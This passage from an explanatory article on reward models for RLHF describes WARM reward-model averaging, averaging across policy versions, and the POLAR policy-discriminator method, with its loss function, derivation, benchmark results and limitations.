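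WARM has one of the clearest tests on an unseen generator. The researchers trained reward models on summaries by GPT-3 variants and tested them on 92,000 pairs of summaries by Google's PaLM models. Before they corrupted any labels, single models and averages of two models were between 75.8% and 76.5% accurate on these pairs, so averaging two models gained less than a percentage point.

The effect on a trained policy was much larger. A policy trained with the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. But the researchers chose the six most accurate of their ten reward models on the PaLM pairs, so they had used labeled answers from models like the one they later trained. A PaLM model also supplied the training labels and judged the final comparison.

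Wolf and colleagues (2025) followed up on these methods by averaging the scores of reward models trained on successive versions of a policy. These models differ in their source policies as well as in their random choices, so they are less likely to share a mistake based on a habit that predicts quality in only one version. This may be why averaging eventually worked almost as well as pooling all the comparisons.

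### POLAR: rewarding closeness to a chosen policy

Instead of hiding authorship from the judge, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (2025) makes it the basis of the reward. Its method, POLAR, first trains a network to tell policies apart. The network sees a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, another answer $y_{\text{same}}$ from the same policy, and an answer $y_{\text{other}}$ from a different policy, all to one prompt. It learns to give the matching answer the higher score:

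$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{ref}},y_{\text{same}})-r(x,y_{\text{ref}},y_{\text{other}})\big).$$

Developers can generate the network's pretraining data in huge quantities because no one has to label which answer is better. They then fine-tune the network on human rankings. To train a policy, they give the network a reference answer from a policy they want to imitate, and the network scores each new answer by how close it is to the reference.

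The justification comes from RLHF's KL-penalized objective, $J(\pi)$. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes it and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Apart from that constant, a reward is just a measure of how much more likely the desired policy is to give an answer than the starting policy is. A network that can measure differences between policies could therefore supply a reward for any desired policy.

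The 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR agreed with human preferences on 81.0% of science and technical pairs, compared with 54.8% for the strongest existing reward models in the paper's comparison. On creative-writing pairs, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark score from 47.4% to 56.3% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5% to 70.5%.

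POLAR had an advantage in the preference tests because it could compare each answer with a good reference answer, which a conventional reward model doesn't see. On a technical question, the reference may contain the solution. The policy results are also weak evidence about unfamiliar policies, since Llama and Qwen are among the model families most likely to appear in a large collection of generators.

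POLAR requires developers to obtain a good reference answer to every training prompt, from people or from a stronger model, and a poor reference can distort the reward. An excellent answer that takes a different approach from the reference may also score badly, which is a bigger problem for short stories than for equations. And if developers already have answers from the policy they want, they could train on those answers, so POLAR has to work better than this imitation to justify the extra step.

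POLAR doesn't remove style from the reward either. Sun and colleagues' classifier could identify a chat model from its words alone, so a network can do well at telling policies apart without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The later training on human rankings has to teach it which differences matter. If that training is incomplete, a policy will earn higher rewards for adopting the reference's habits, including its lists and stock phrases. Unlike an ordinary reward model, which stores its source policy's habits in its weights, POLAR takes these habits from a reference the developer can inspect and replace.
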